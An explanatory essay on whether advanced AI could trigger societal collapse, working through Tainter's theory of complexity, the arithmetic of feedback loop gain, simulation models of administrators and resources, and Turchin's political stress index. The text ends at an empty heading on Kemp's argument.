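# Could advanced AI cause societal collapse? The feedback mechanisms and the evidence for them

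## What collapse means and how a feedback can cause it

Societal collapse is a rapid, large and lasting loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity. Complexity here means the number of specialised roles, institutions and controls that a society has, each of which takes resources to sustain. Archaeologists and historians use the term for cases such as the end of the Western Roman Empire, the abandonment of the Classic Maya cities and the fall of the palace states of Mycenaean Greece.

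Some researchers now ask whether AI could cause something similar in industrial societies. They mostly mean transformative AI, which is capable enough to change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of the routes they propose involve a feedback, in which a loss in one part of a society causes losses elsewhere, which then deepen the first.

### Tainter's definition

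In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter gave the most widely used definition of collapse, a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he considers a failed attempt at empire building. "Rapid" means within a few decades. He calls smaller or slower losses "weakness and decline".

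The definition comes with a list of signs, though a society need not show all of them to count as collapsed. After a collapse, people and regions specialise less, and differences of rank shrink. Rulers control and coordinate less of the economy, and less information passes between the centre and the outlying areas. Trade declines, each government rules a smaller territory, and people build fewer monuments.

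Mycenaean Greece shows most of these features. After about 1200 BC its palaces fell one after another, writing disappeared, and the skilled artisans seem to have vanished. Archaeologists count 320 occupied settlements in the thirteenth century BC, 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh.

Those figures span two centuries, which is hard to reconcile with "a few decades". Rome fits even less well, since *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a survey of explanations of collapse, treats its collapse as lasting some 400 years. In practice, speed is the loosest part of the definition, and a slow AI-driven loss might or might not count as collapse.

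Tainter also treats collapse as a political event, which art and thought may survive. Confucius, for example, wrote during the period of Chinese disunity that began when the Western Chou dynasty fell in 771 BC and lasted until 221 BC.

### What collapse is not

In a recession, output and employment fall for months or a few years while courts, tax offices, hospitals and trades carry on. Even a very deep recession becomes a collapse only if these roles and institutions disappear.

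Human extinction is the other extreme. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is a failure-mode analysis, which examines the routes by which AI could do extreme harm and the barriers that would have to fail along each one. It uses "extinction" only for the death of every living human, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not qualify. Because people are widely dispersed and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, an argument for extinction needs a further mechanism that would kill the survivors.

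A third outcome is easier to confuse with collapse. People might remain numerous and prosperous, in an economy that runs well, yet lose any real influence over where their society is going. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment when it happens step by step. Such a society need not have collapsed by Tainter's signs, because it could have more specialisation, central control and information flow than any society today.

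### Recoverable and irreversible collapse

Sienicki and Sienicki define the collapse of a civilisation as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain it. A collapse is irreversible if people survive but permanently lose the conditions needed to restore enough of those capacities. Recovery does not have to bring back the old institutions.

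How long a collapse lasts is a separate question from whether people can recover from it. The Egyptian Old Kingdom fell in 2181 BC, and by Tainter's chronology order began to return fifty years later. On the Mesopotamian plain, after a collapse between the seventh and tenth centuries AD, the occupied area shrank to about six per cent of its extent 500 years earlier. The region belonged mainly to nomads until the modern era, but people did eventually build cities and states there again.

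As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failure to recover by some date shows only that recovery has not happened yet. Someone who calls a loss irreversible therefore has to explain why every realistic means of recovery would fail.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two questions with a formula. Let *p* be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and *Q* the probability that, given such a catastrophe, humanity still avoids all the permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment). The risk of a permanent outcome alongside a catastrophe is then *p* × (1 − *Q*). With made-up values of 10 per cent for *p* and 95 per cent for *Q*, this risk is 0.5 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either value. They add a separate term for permanent losses that occur without a catastrophe, which could include gradual disempowerment.

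### Why single causes explain too little

Most popular explanations of collapse name one cause, such as drought, invasion or class conflict. Roman objects that the societies in question had usually faced the same threat before and survived it. Barbarians had attacked the Roman frontier many times. Earthquakes repeatedly destroyed the palaces of Minoan Crete, and Tainter says the Minoans rebuilt them more splendidly each time until the last.

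Scarcity is a weak explanation for the same reason. Societies develop administrations, divisions of labour and new techniques partly to cope with shortages, so a shortage tends to make them more complex at first. Every stratified society has had class conflict and bad rulers from the start. Roman considers it cherry-picking to single out the invasion or revolt that came just before the end, because that doesn't explain how the society had become so fragile.

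The argument has a gap, because shocks differ in size. A society that got through ten droughts may still fail in an eleventh that lasts three times as long. Roman grants that a catastrophe can destroy a place outright, as Vesuvius destroyed Pompeii, but replies that such events rarely reach far enough to bring down a whole civilisation. That seems right for most of the historical cases, so a single cause can explain part of a collapse but usually not all of it.

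The argument also fits AI badly because no society has yet handed most of its skilled work to machines. We therefore have no example of a society surviving this or failing because of it.

### Feedback as a causal loop

Roman's alternative is to trace how the parts of a society affect one another, using a causal loop diagram. The oldest example comes from Thomas Malthus, who wrote about population and food in 1798. A diagram of his example has an arrow from population to available food, marked with a minus sign because more people eat more and leave less food. A second arrow runs from available food to population, marked with a plus sign because more food supports more people.

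In this loop, a rise in population reduces food per person, which then reduces population. This is a balancing feedback, in which a change sets off a response that reduces it. But the correction may come late and be steep if the population has already grown beyond what its land can support, a condition called overshoot.

The economist Ester Boserup added a second loop. She argued that population pressure leads farmers to develop more intensive methods. On the diagram, a plus arrow runs from population to a new item, "technology", and another runs from technology to food. The existing arrow from food to population closes the loop. All three arrows are positive, so a rise in population leads to a further rise. This is a reinforcing feedback, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction.

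Both loops can operate in one society. The Maya responded to population growth and unreliable rain by building raised fields, terraces and reservoirs, an example of Boserup's loop, but their land still had a finite capacity. Boserup also held that intensive farming yields more per field but less per hour of labour, and Tainter later extended this observation to problem-solving in general. Roman concludes that the two loops may operate on different timescales, with new methods delaying Malthus's limit but not necessarily removing it.

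The same reinforcing loop that helped a society grow can also speed its decline. If the population falls in Boserup's loop, fewer people keep up fewer techniques, so the land yields less and feeds fewer people. The signs in the diagram show the direction of each effect but not its strength, so a loop that looks frightening may be made up of effects that are real but tiny.

### Loop gain

The missing quantity is the loop gain, *g*: the further change that one unit of change produces after one trip round the loop. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, sets out the arithmetic for the climate, and it holds for any loop in which each round of effects is proportional to the one before. (Roe calls *g* the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the total amplification.)

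Suppose a shock closes 100 workshops, and every two closures deprive the remaining workshops of enough suppliers and customers to close one more on average, so *g* is 0.5. The first round closes 50 more, the next 25, then 12 or 13, and the total approaches 200. In general, an initial loss *L* grows to a total *T* = *L* + *gL* + *g*²*L* + …. Everything after the first term equals *gT*, so *T* = *L* + *gT*, which gives *T* = *L*/(1 − *g*).

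| Loop gain *g* | Further closures in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Final total from an initial 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50, 25, 12.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 90, 81, 72.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100, 100, 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 110, 121, 133.1 | no limit, and accelerating |

A reinforcing feedback does not have to run away, though Roe notes that people often assume it must. The effects die out if the feedback factor is below 1, but at 1 or above they keep growing until something outside the calculation stops them. For a society, that might be outside help or having little left to lose.

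The total loss rises more steeply as *g* approaches 1. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5 times the initial loss, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 10 to 20 times. When *g* is close to 1, a small error in measuring it therefore causes a very large error in the forecast.

Feedback loops acting together can also amplify a change by more than the sum of their separate effects. Roe gives the example of one feedback that would by itself multiply a change by 1.5 and another that would double it. Together they multiply the change by 6, because their loop gains of one third and one half add. Adding their separate extra effects would give only 2.5. Several AI-related feedbacks, each harmless when studied alone, could in principle be dangerous together.

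Balancing loops have negative gains, which are added to the same sum. A reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.9 makes the total loss ten times the initial loss. Adding a balancing loop with a gain of −0.25 lowers the combined gain to 0.65, and the total is then less than three times the initial loss. Counting only the reinforcing loops therefore overstates the danger, perhaps by a lot.

A higher gain also spreads the loss over more rounds. At *g* = 0.5, about 97 per cent of the eventual loss has occurred after four rounds, but at 0.9 reaching that share takes 32. If each round lasts a year, the far more destructive loop takes decades, so a gradual start is not evidence that the outcome will be mild.

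### Thresholds and hysteresis

In a real society, *g* changes with circumstances. Savings, grain stores and spare staff absorb losses until they run out. If *g* is 0.6 while the stores are full and 1.1 once they are empty, an extra loss of 100 grows to a total of 250 in the first state and keeps growing in the second. The point at which the stores run out is a threshold, a level beyond which a small change moves a system into a different lasting state.

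The effects of crossing a threshold may be slow to appear. Carbon Brief's *Understanding climate feedbacks* gives the example of the Greenland ice sheet. There is probably a temperature beyond which the loss of much of its ice becomes inevitable, but the full effect on sea level would take millennia. Nobody has located such a threshold for AI and society. Sienicki and Sienicki draw a smooth S-shaped curve to illustrate how several changes together could make harm rise steeply, but they state that they have not calibrated it.

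Hysteresis means that removing the cause of a change does not by itself restore the earlier state. For example, a town's only hospital might close when the population drops below 20,000. A new one would not open when the population climbed back to 20,000, because founding a hospital takes more money and trained people than keeping one open. The town may need 30,000 inhabitants to get a hospital again. Such a loss is hard to undo but not permanent, and much of the argument about AI concerns losses of this kind.

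Anyone arguing that AI could cause a collapse therefore has to show that each link in the proposed loop exists and that the gain is high enough for the loop to sustain itself. If they claim the damage would be lasting, they also have to show that people could not reverse it. There is often good evidence that the links exist, but we can infer little from it about the gain or whether the damage could be reversed.

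### AI in late 2026, and four views of the danger

By then, AI had spread widely through business but was doing only a modest part of the work. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of US businesses paid for an AI product or service in September, according to an index that the payments company Ramp builds from corporate spending. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts Census Bureau survey results up to October, when 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees, and between 21 and 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50, said they had used AI in the past two weeks. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a national survey in which 45.2 per cent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, but for only 6.3 per cent of all working hours.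 In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. An economy run largely by AI is still a projection, and most of the evidence about its feedbacks comes from this early stage.

Researchers who look ahead to such an economy start from four views of why societies fail or last. The first, Tainter's, is that complexity brings diminishing returns until a society can no longer sustain it. The second is that inequality and conflict among elites leave a society unable to absorb shocks that it once survived. The third, which is newer and specific to AI, is that institutions have served people partly because they depended on people, and that AI could end that dependence. The fourth view opposes the other three. It holds that prices, governments and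 habits adjust well before losses can compound, because the balancing loops described above are strong.

The four views disagree on questions that evidence can at least partly settle. One is how closely past collapses resemble anything that AI might cause. Others are about particular feedback loops: whether people could regain skills they had lost to automation, whether layoffs could cause a lasting fall in demand, and whether energy and materials could run short. The views also differ on whether governments would keep the means and the motive to respond, and whether a local failure could spread through connected systems faster than people could contain it.

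## The view that complexity becomes too costly to maintain

In Tainter's account of collapse, societies become more complex as they deal with droughts, invasions, shortages and unrest. They usually respond by adding something, such as a new government office, a larger army or an irrigation system. The early additions tend to be well worth their cost, but later ones bring less benefit for the same cost or more, and the society still has to pay to maintain the earlier ones. Tainter argues that this eventually leaves it too weak to survive a shock it could once have absorbed.

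### The argument step by step

Tainter treats societies as organisations for solving problems. They need energy to keep running, and more complex societies need more per person. The rest of his argument depends on the claim that investment in complexity often reaches a point of declining marginal returns, after which each extra unit of investment brings less benefit than the one before. For example, a kingdom's first hundred tax collectors might cover its rich provinces and the next hundred, on the same pay, only its poor ones. Total revenue still rises, but each new collector brings in less.

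The costs persist because societies seldom remove what they have added. Standing armies rarely shrink, and monuments need upkeep. People also come to feel entitled to benefits, as the urban poor of Rome did with free food and entertainment, so rulers have to keep paying for them just to prevent unrest. Some complexity also creates more work. Tainter borrows an example from the economist Mancur Olson, in which lobbyists look for loopholes in a regulation, officials write new rules to close them, and both sides hire more specialists.

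Tainter argues that societies keep adding complexity past the point where it is most beneficial because they keep facing new problems. Hunter-gatherers can disperse when food runs short, but a dense population has nowhere to go, so it usually has to organise itself further. In an interview with McKenzie in *Fragile, impermanent things* (2025), he named only one complex society that had survived by simplifying, the Byzantine Empire, which was forced to do so after the Arab conquests had halved its revenue.

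As returns decline, a society begins to spend its stored surplus and spare capacity on ordinary running costs. It then has to meet the next large shock out of its current budget, and even if it succeeds, it is weaker when another shock comes. Meanwhile, taxpayers get less for their taxes, so provinces, peasants and merchants have more reason to break away, or at least not to defend the state. The rulers have to spend more to win them over or coerce them, which adds to the burden on everyone else. This reinforcing feedback makes up most of Tainter's account of the final decline.

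From then on, Tainter considers collapse a matter of probability, because given enough time a shock will come that the society cannot withstand. He doesn't predict when, and he says that the Romans and the Maya endured declining returns for centuries. A theory that allows so long a delay is hard to refute and not much use for forecasting.

### The evidence from research

Tainter supports the claim about declining returns with figures from farming, energy, administration, education and science. Between 1914 and 1967, for example, the British navy shrank from 542 capital ships to 114, while the number of Admiralty officials and clerks rose from 4,366 to 33,574.

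Research matters especially because new discoveries might make up for a society's declining returns elsewhere. Tainter reports that US patents per scientist and engineer fell continuously from 1900. The number of industrial research staff, excluding those on government-financed projects, grew 5.6 times between 1930 and 1954, but corporate patents rose by only 23 per cent between the late 1930s and the late 1950s. The economist Fritz Machlup, who compiled some of these data, thought military research explained most of the decline in patenting, since it seldom leads to patents. Tainter replies that the decline began before the Second World War, and that patenting also slowed in fields with little military connection, such as sewing machines and typewriters.

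Joseph Tainter thinks researchers start with general problems that are cheap to solve. For example, the basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000. The diseases that remain are harder to cure, and each cure adds less to the average lifespan.

His figures on medicine are less convincing. The United States spent 3.3 per cent of its national product on health in 1930, when life expectancy was 59.7 years, and 10.5 per cent in 1982, when it was 74.5. Tainter divides life expectancy by the percentage spent and concludes that the productivity of health care fell by more than 57 per cent. But he credits health care with every year of life, including those that people would have lived without it. If life expectancy without health care would have been 55 in both years, the gain per percentage point of spending rose from about 1.4 years to 1.9.

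Later work on research as a whole seemed to confirm the decline. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the number of Americans in research and development had grown more than twentyfold since 1930 while their productivity fell sharply, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The World Economic Forum (2017) reports the group's estimate that the economy has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Tainter and his colleagues later examined three million patents. Gilbert writes in *The End of Invention?* that they found research teams have grown dramatically since the mid-1970s and patents per inventor have dropped.

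Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this reading in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked patents to Census Bureau records of all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, and found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 1 per cent later received about 0.26 per cent more patents, compared with 0.48 per cent more by the 2010s. Bloom and colleagues had inferred the productivity of research from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, market structure and other factors. Fort and colleagues found that a firm's patents contributed to its growth about as much as before, and that growth from other sources had weakened.

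The two patent studies don't necessarily conflict, because one counts inventors and the other counts money. Teams may list more inventors on each patent without spending more. Patents also cover only some ideas. Even so, the evidence that each research dollar buys less is weaker than it looked a few years ago, and that claim was among the best-documented parts of Tainter's case. Fort and colleagues' data end before most firms began using generative AI, so they cannot show whether it has changed the returns to research.

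### Why new energy can postpone the outcome

A society with declining returns on complexity can keep going if it finds a new source of energy, which Tainter calls an energy subsidy. Ancient states usually got this energy by conquest. Conquest yielded the most at the start, when the conquerors seized what their new subjects had stored up, and less once they had to garrison and govern the territory. Industrial societies used coal, oil and gas instead. Tainter told McKenzie that complexity now seems free to us because fossil fuels supply the energy it needs.

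A new energy source raises the marginal return for a time, possibly a long one, but the return then declines again from a higher level of complexity and cost. Tainter admitted to McKenzie that when oil reached $140 a barrel in 2008 he thought the end might be coming, because he had not foreseen fracking. The episode fits his theory, since new energy did relieve the strain, but it also shows that the theory gives little indication of when a society will run out of options.

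Tainter adds that a state that simplified on its own would risk domination by its rivals, so competing states all keep investing in complexity even when the returns are poor. He infers that no modern country can collapse by itself, and that the next collapse, if there is one, will be global.

### A model of labourers and administrators

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned the theory into a simulation. Their society has 400 nodes, each standing for something like a family line, with social ties between randomly chosen pairs. At the start every node is a labourer. A labourer who becomes an administrator stops producing energy, but all the labourers with a tie to that administrator become "coordinated" and produce more. Total output is

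*E* = *R*(*N*<sub>L</sub> + *N*<sub>C</sub><sup>φ</sup>)

*N*<sub>L</sub> is the number of uncoordinated labourers and *N*<sub>C</sub> the number of coordinated ones. The exponent φ measures how much coordination helps. Schunck and colleagues set it at 1.05 in their main example, so doubling the number of coordinated labourers slightly more than doubles their output. *R* is the available resources. It changes randomly at each step and is usually a little below 1, but occasionally it is much lower, which represents a shock.

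Each node needs one unit of energy, so the society needs 400. Whenever output falls short, the society appoints one more administrator, choosing the coordinated labourer with the most ties. In the basic version, it never dismisses any administrators.

In a step where *R* is 1, 400 labourers with no administrators produce 400 units. With five administrators coordinating the other 395 nodes, output is 395<sup>1.05</sup>, or about 533. With 200 administrators coordinating the other 200, it is only about 261. The 533 is a best case because it assumes that all 395 labourers are coordinated, while each administrator in these networks has ties to only some of them (about 40, if a tenth of all possible ties exist). The first few administrators each bring many labourers under coordination, but later ones add very few, and each still leaves one fewer labourer producing.

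The model's rules also determine the chance of a shortfall, since *R* falls below any value *x* between 0 and 1 with probability *x*<sup>15</sup>. The table assumes that any administrators coordinate everyone else.

| Administrators | Labourers | Output when *R* = 1 | Chance of a shortfall at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| 5 | 395 | 533 | 1.4% |
| 50 | 350 | 469 | 9% |
| 75 | 325 | 434 | 29% |
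| 100 | 300 | 399 | 100% |
| 200 | 200 | 261 | 100% |

After the early gains, the society responds to each shortfall by appointing another administrator, which makes the next shortfall more likely. Once there are 100 administrators, output falls short even when *R* is 1, so the loop continues without further shocks. The society then appoints another administrator at every step, and 300 steps later it has no labourers left.

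Schunck and colleagues also tested a version of the model with social mobility, in which each node has a small probability of switching roles at every step. The result depends on whether more than one node switches per step on average, which in a society of 400 requires a probability above 1/400. Above this threshold, when nearly everyone is an administrator, switching returns more than one administrator to labour per step on average, while shortfalls add at most one. The society can then avoid total collapse for a very long time. Lower rates of switching can hasten collapse, because while administrators are few, random switching creates more of them than it removes.

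When each node in this model had a 2 per cent chance of switching, the society lasted beyond 5,000 steps, but slightly more than half its nodes were administrators and it produced only about half the energy it needed. Schunck and colleagues found that raising φ also lengthened survival, and that the society needed a minimum density of ties.

The collapse depends heavily on the rule that every shortage creates a permanent administrator. Schunck and colleagues defend the rule by citing Tainter's view that societies seldom simplify on purpose. That is reasonable for an illustration, but the model then assumes one of Tainter's main claims and cannot test it. They also mention an earlier model by Guzmán and colleagues, in which a warrior class could grow only as far as the food supply allowed. In that model, collapse became less common once societies were complex and could farm intensively. The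 risk of collapse seems to depend greatly on whether a society must have the resources to support a new position before creating it.

### Why late cuts may not restore prosperity

Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, used system dynamics, a method that tracks how quantities build up and drain away. Their model has four stocks: natural resources, the economy, bureaucracy (including the army, nobility and priests) and pollution. The economy draws on resources, bureaucracy draws on the economy, and all three end up as pollution.

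Production, the flow from resources into the economy, is proportional to the stock of resources, the stock of economic capital, and one plus the size of the bureaucracy. Bureaucracy therefore raises production directly, but it also uses up the economic capital that production depends on. In the main run, nothing replenishes the resources. The economy and the bureaucracy grow and then shrink, and in most runs they shrink faster than they grew.

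Bardi and colleagues then plotted production against the size of the bureaucracy. The curve shows hysteresis, meaning that production at a given size of bureaucracy is lower during the decline than it was during the growth. They conclude that halving the cost of bureaucracy late in the process would not restore the earlier prosperity.

This happens because the society has by then used up much of its resources. Bardi and colleagues drew their conclusion from the curve and did not simulate a government making cuts, so the model does not show how much an early or late reform would help. They also obtained a similar curve from a simpler version of the model with no separate bureaucracy, and from historical data on American whaling, using the fleet's tonnage in place of complexity. The hysteresis therefore probably comes more from the depletion of a limited resource than from the cost of administration.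 It is good evidence that a society cannot always return to an earlier state by spending less on officials, but weak evidence for Tainter's mechanism.

### How AI might change the returns

Tainter has been reluctant to apply his theory to current events, including in interviews in August 2025 and February 2026, according to Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* (2026). In an older interview, the architectural historian Kazys Varnelis asked him whether innovation, including digital technology, could prevent a collapse. Tainter called relying on innovation "a faith-based approach to the future". He said that research becomes costlier, and that a technology that saves a resource makes it cheaper to use, so people use more of it. Economists call the second effect the Jevons paradox. If it held for AI, organisations might demand far more paperwork as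 it became cheaper to produce.

Neither model includes AI, so any link between AI and their parameters is an interpretation. In the hopeful case, AI makes coordination and discovery easier. If it helps coordinated people produce more, it raises φ in the model of Schunck and colleagues. If it allows one administrator to manage more people, it increases the number of ties. AI might also do the administrators' work, leaving people free to produce. No parameter represents that, but it would remove the main disadvantage of adding administrators in the model, which is that each one takes the place of a labourer.

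In the model of Bardi and colleagues, the effect of AI would depend on what it discovered. A new energy source would enlarge the stock of resources or replenish it. AI that only sped up extraction would raise the rate of production, and the society would use up a fixed stock sooner.

In the less hopeful case, AI adds to the complexity that societies have to maintain. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) makes this argument about computing in general. It argues that digital technology makes today's social complexity possible, but that it needs mines, chip factories, data centres and networks, and is hard to give up once societies have organised themselves around it. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that can etch the most advanced chips. Girard and colleagues favour a planned reduction in computing, and their literature review excluded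 articles that took economic growth for granted. Their paper is thus a useful account of the burdens of computing, but it does not weigh them against the benefits.

AI would itself require electricity, people to check its output, and repairs when it fails. In the model of Schunck and colleagues, these requirements would raise the energy each node needs. If AI systems were hard to remove, nodes would be less likely to switch out of an administrative role, and if AI caused new kinds of accidents, low values of *R* would become more common.

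The next table shows how the benefits and costs could offset each other. The last column gives the number of administrators at which output falls short even when *R* is 1, again assuming they coordinate everyone else. The values of φ and of the energy need are invented.

| Assumed effect of AI | φ | Energy need per node | Administrators at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1 | 100 |
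| Better coordination | 1.10 | 1 | 168 |
| Higher upkeep | 1.05 | 1.1 | 71 |
| Better coordination and higher upkeep | 1.10 | 1.1 | 147 |
| Better coordination and much higher upkeep | 1.10 | 1.33 | 100 |

If AI raised φ from 1.05 to 1.10, the society could support many more administrators before reaching the threshold, but an increase of about a third in everyone's energy needs would cancel that gain. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect AI to cause or prevent a collapse. The outcome depends on the size of the gain relative to all the resources required, including those for computing, checking and failed attempts.

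Tainter's point about rival states could apply here too, though this is again an interpretation. A company or an army may have to adopt AI because its competitors have. If their advances cancel out, all of them bear the cost and none gains an advantage. Some of that spending would still benefit everyone else, for instance if companies competed by finding better medicines.

### The difficulty of measuring complexity

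These claims are hard to test because there is no agreed measure of complexity. Tainter says that a quantitative test is impossible for ancient societies, since none of them kept the necessary records, and that such data are hard to obtain even for modern ones. Other researchers have used whatever proxies were available. Schunck and colleagues count administrators. Bardi and colleagues use the size of the army for the Roman Empire and the output of services for a computer model of the modern world.

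Different measures of complexity could move in opposite directions as AI spreads. Suppose an insurer replaces 50 claims clerks with an AI system and five people who supervise it. The firm is now much simpler if complexity is measured by the number of administrators. But it also now depends on a software supplier, a data centre and procedures for catching errors, so it may be more complex than before under Tainter's definition, which counts roles, institutions and controls.

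Without an agreed measure, the theory is also too easy to fit to any outcome. Tainter told Varnelis that the financial crisis of 2008 came partly from too little complexity, because regulators had not kept up with the new financial products. He may well be right, but if a society can fail from too much complexity or too little, the theory makes a prediction only when someone can say beforehand whether the society has more or less complexity than is best for it. Tainter wrote that it was difficult to know whether industrial society as a whole had reached the point of declining returns.

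## The view that inequality and elite conflict make societies fragile

Tainter weighs the burdens and benefits of complexity for a society as a whole, while other researchers study how they are distributed within it. They argue that a society becomes fragile as wealth and power concentrate at the top, because ordinary people lose their reasons to support it while the rich and ambitious fight over who runs it. Peter Turchin, a former ecologist who now models history, has put this view into equations. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, has applied a broader version of it to 5,000 years of states and empires.

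### Falling wages and surplus elites

Turchin uses structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone developed in a 1991 book on revolutions. Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until a trigger releases it. In *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013), Turchin tries to measure the pressure and considers the triggers nearly unpredictable.

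The theory starts from the relative wage, a typical worker's wage divided by the country's output (GDP) per person. Turchin prefers this to the labour share, the fraction of national income paid as wages, because the labour share includes the multimillion-dollar salaries of chief executives and corporate lawyers. The relative wage falls when there are more workers than jobs, or when employers and governments hold pay down. The income that workers lose goes to the elite. At first this makes the elite richer, but it also makes them more numerous, because cheap labour helps ambitious commoners build fortunes.

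Eventually more people want elite positions than the society can provide, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites", who have the education and contacts to organise other discontented people.

For this to be a reinforcing feedback, elite conflict has to push wages down again. Turchin's best example is the United States in the 1970s. Top incomes and fortunes shrank, and business leaders who had made peace with the unions turned against them. By the early 1980s, employers were illegally firing union supporters in about a third of unionisation campaigns. Turchin concedes that most economists think unions have little effect on overall wages. His equations also lack this link, since wages affect elite numbers but not the reverse. He deliberately leaves out the balancing feedbacks that would eventually reduce violence. The model therefore describes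 a chain of effects, so nobody can calculate a loop gain from it.

### The political stress index

Turchin combines the pressures in a Political Stress Indicator, which multiplies three components.

| Component | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) | (1/*w*) × urban share of the population × share aged 20–29 | A low relative wage *w*, more people in cities, more young adults |
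| Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) | (1/*ε*) × *E*/(*sN*) | A low average elite income *ε* (relative to GDP per person), more elites *E* for each government job *sN* |
| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (*Y*/*G*) × *D* | More state debt *Y* relative to GDP *G*, more public distrust *D* |

*N* is the population and *s* is the number of government employees per person. If all three components rise by half, their average also rises by half, but the index rises to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times its earlier value. Turchin states that multiplying the components is an assumption. It is reasonable if angry crowds achieve little without leaders and a solvent, trusted government can cope with both.

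A second equation gives the yearly change in *e*, the elites' share of the population:

change in *e* = *μ*<sub>0</sub>(*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*)/*w*

Here *w*<sub>0</sub> is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and *μ*<sub>0</sub> sets how fast the elites' share changes. Turchin uses *w*<sub>0</sub> = 1 and *μ*<sub>0</sub> = 0.1 for the twentieth-century United States. Suppose the relative wage *w* and the elites' share *e* both start at 1, and *w* then drops to 0.8 and stays there. The elites' share grows by 0.1 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.025 a year, so after 20 years it is 50% larger. Their average income is *ε* = (1 − *λw*)/*e*, where *λ*, the share of the population in work, is about 0.5. The next table shows the results relative to the start, with everything else held constant.

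| Stage | MMP | EMP | SFD | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after the relative wage falls by 20% | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Twenty years later | 1.25 | 1.88 | 1 | 2.3 |
| The same, with state debt doubled relative to GDP | 1.25 | 1.88 | 2 | 4.7 |

The index hardly moves at first, because the elites are richer and have less to fight over. It more than doubles once the elites grow in number, and doubles again with the debt. Averaging the components in the last row would give only 1.7, so much of the high reading comes from multiplying them instead. The index also has no fixed danger level. A value of 4.7 means pressure has risen a great deal, but it doesn't give the probability of a civil war.

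### How well the index has performed

In Turchin's model of the northern United States before the Civil War, relative wages fall after 1820, the number of elites grows after 1840 and his political stress index rises sharply in the 1850s. This matches the history well, though he set some of the parameters using the same data. He also held the index's third component, state fiscal distress, constant because the government had no fiscal crisis.

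For the recent United States, he was limited to what he could measure, so he used the legal minimum wage to represent every non-market influence on pay, including union power and social norms. He chose a five-year delay because it made the model's turning point match the real one. He defends these choices by saying that the minimum wage reflects the attitudes of its time, and that the model also reproduced smaller rises and falls in wages that he had not expected it to capture.

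Nobody has a direct count of elites either. Turchin's model implies that their share of the population has roughly tripled since 1980. As a check, he notes that the share of households worth over $1 million (in 1995 dollars) rose from 2.9 per cent in 1983 to 6.3 per cent in 2007, and the share worth over $5 million from 0.29 to 1.26 per cent. The number of candidates for the House of Representatives grew by 54 per cent between 2000 and 2010, but fell in 2012. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), who also use the index in *Political Stress*, acknowledge that parts of it require modelling, extrapolation or an educated guess.

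In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that the whole approach is too vague to test. He complains that "elite" sometimes means people with high incomes and sometimes the holders of rare positions such as elected office. He adds that Turchin's two eras of American instability, from the 1850s to the 1910s and from the 1970s to the present, are so long that they could fit almost anything. The first complaint is fair, since the EMP formula combines average elite income with competition for government jobs.

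Turchin can answer the charge that he fitted his theory to the past by pointing to a forecast. In 2010 he predicted growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade, and he and Andrey Korotayev reassessed that prediction in 2020, as he notes in *Research Program*. *Why Unrest and Political Violence Is Predicted to Peak in the 2020s* (Turchin 2016) then forecast that peak for the United States. The unrest of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 make this look prescient, and he deserves some credit, but a single correct forecast of more instability can't show that surplus elites caused it.

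The theory is also about revolutions and civil wars, which usually fall short of collapse in Tainter's sense. The United States, for example, became more complex after its Civil War. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025), which Turchin co-authored, compared 168 historical crises and found that their consequences varied widely, were uncorrelated with one another and were largely unpredictable. Hoyer (2025) looks at societies that came under the same kind of pressure and reformed in time, and Turchin counts the New Deal as an American example. So even a reliable index of pressure would not show whether a crisis will end in reform, war or collapse.

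### Kemp's argument about seizable wealth

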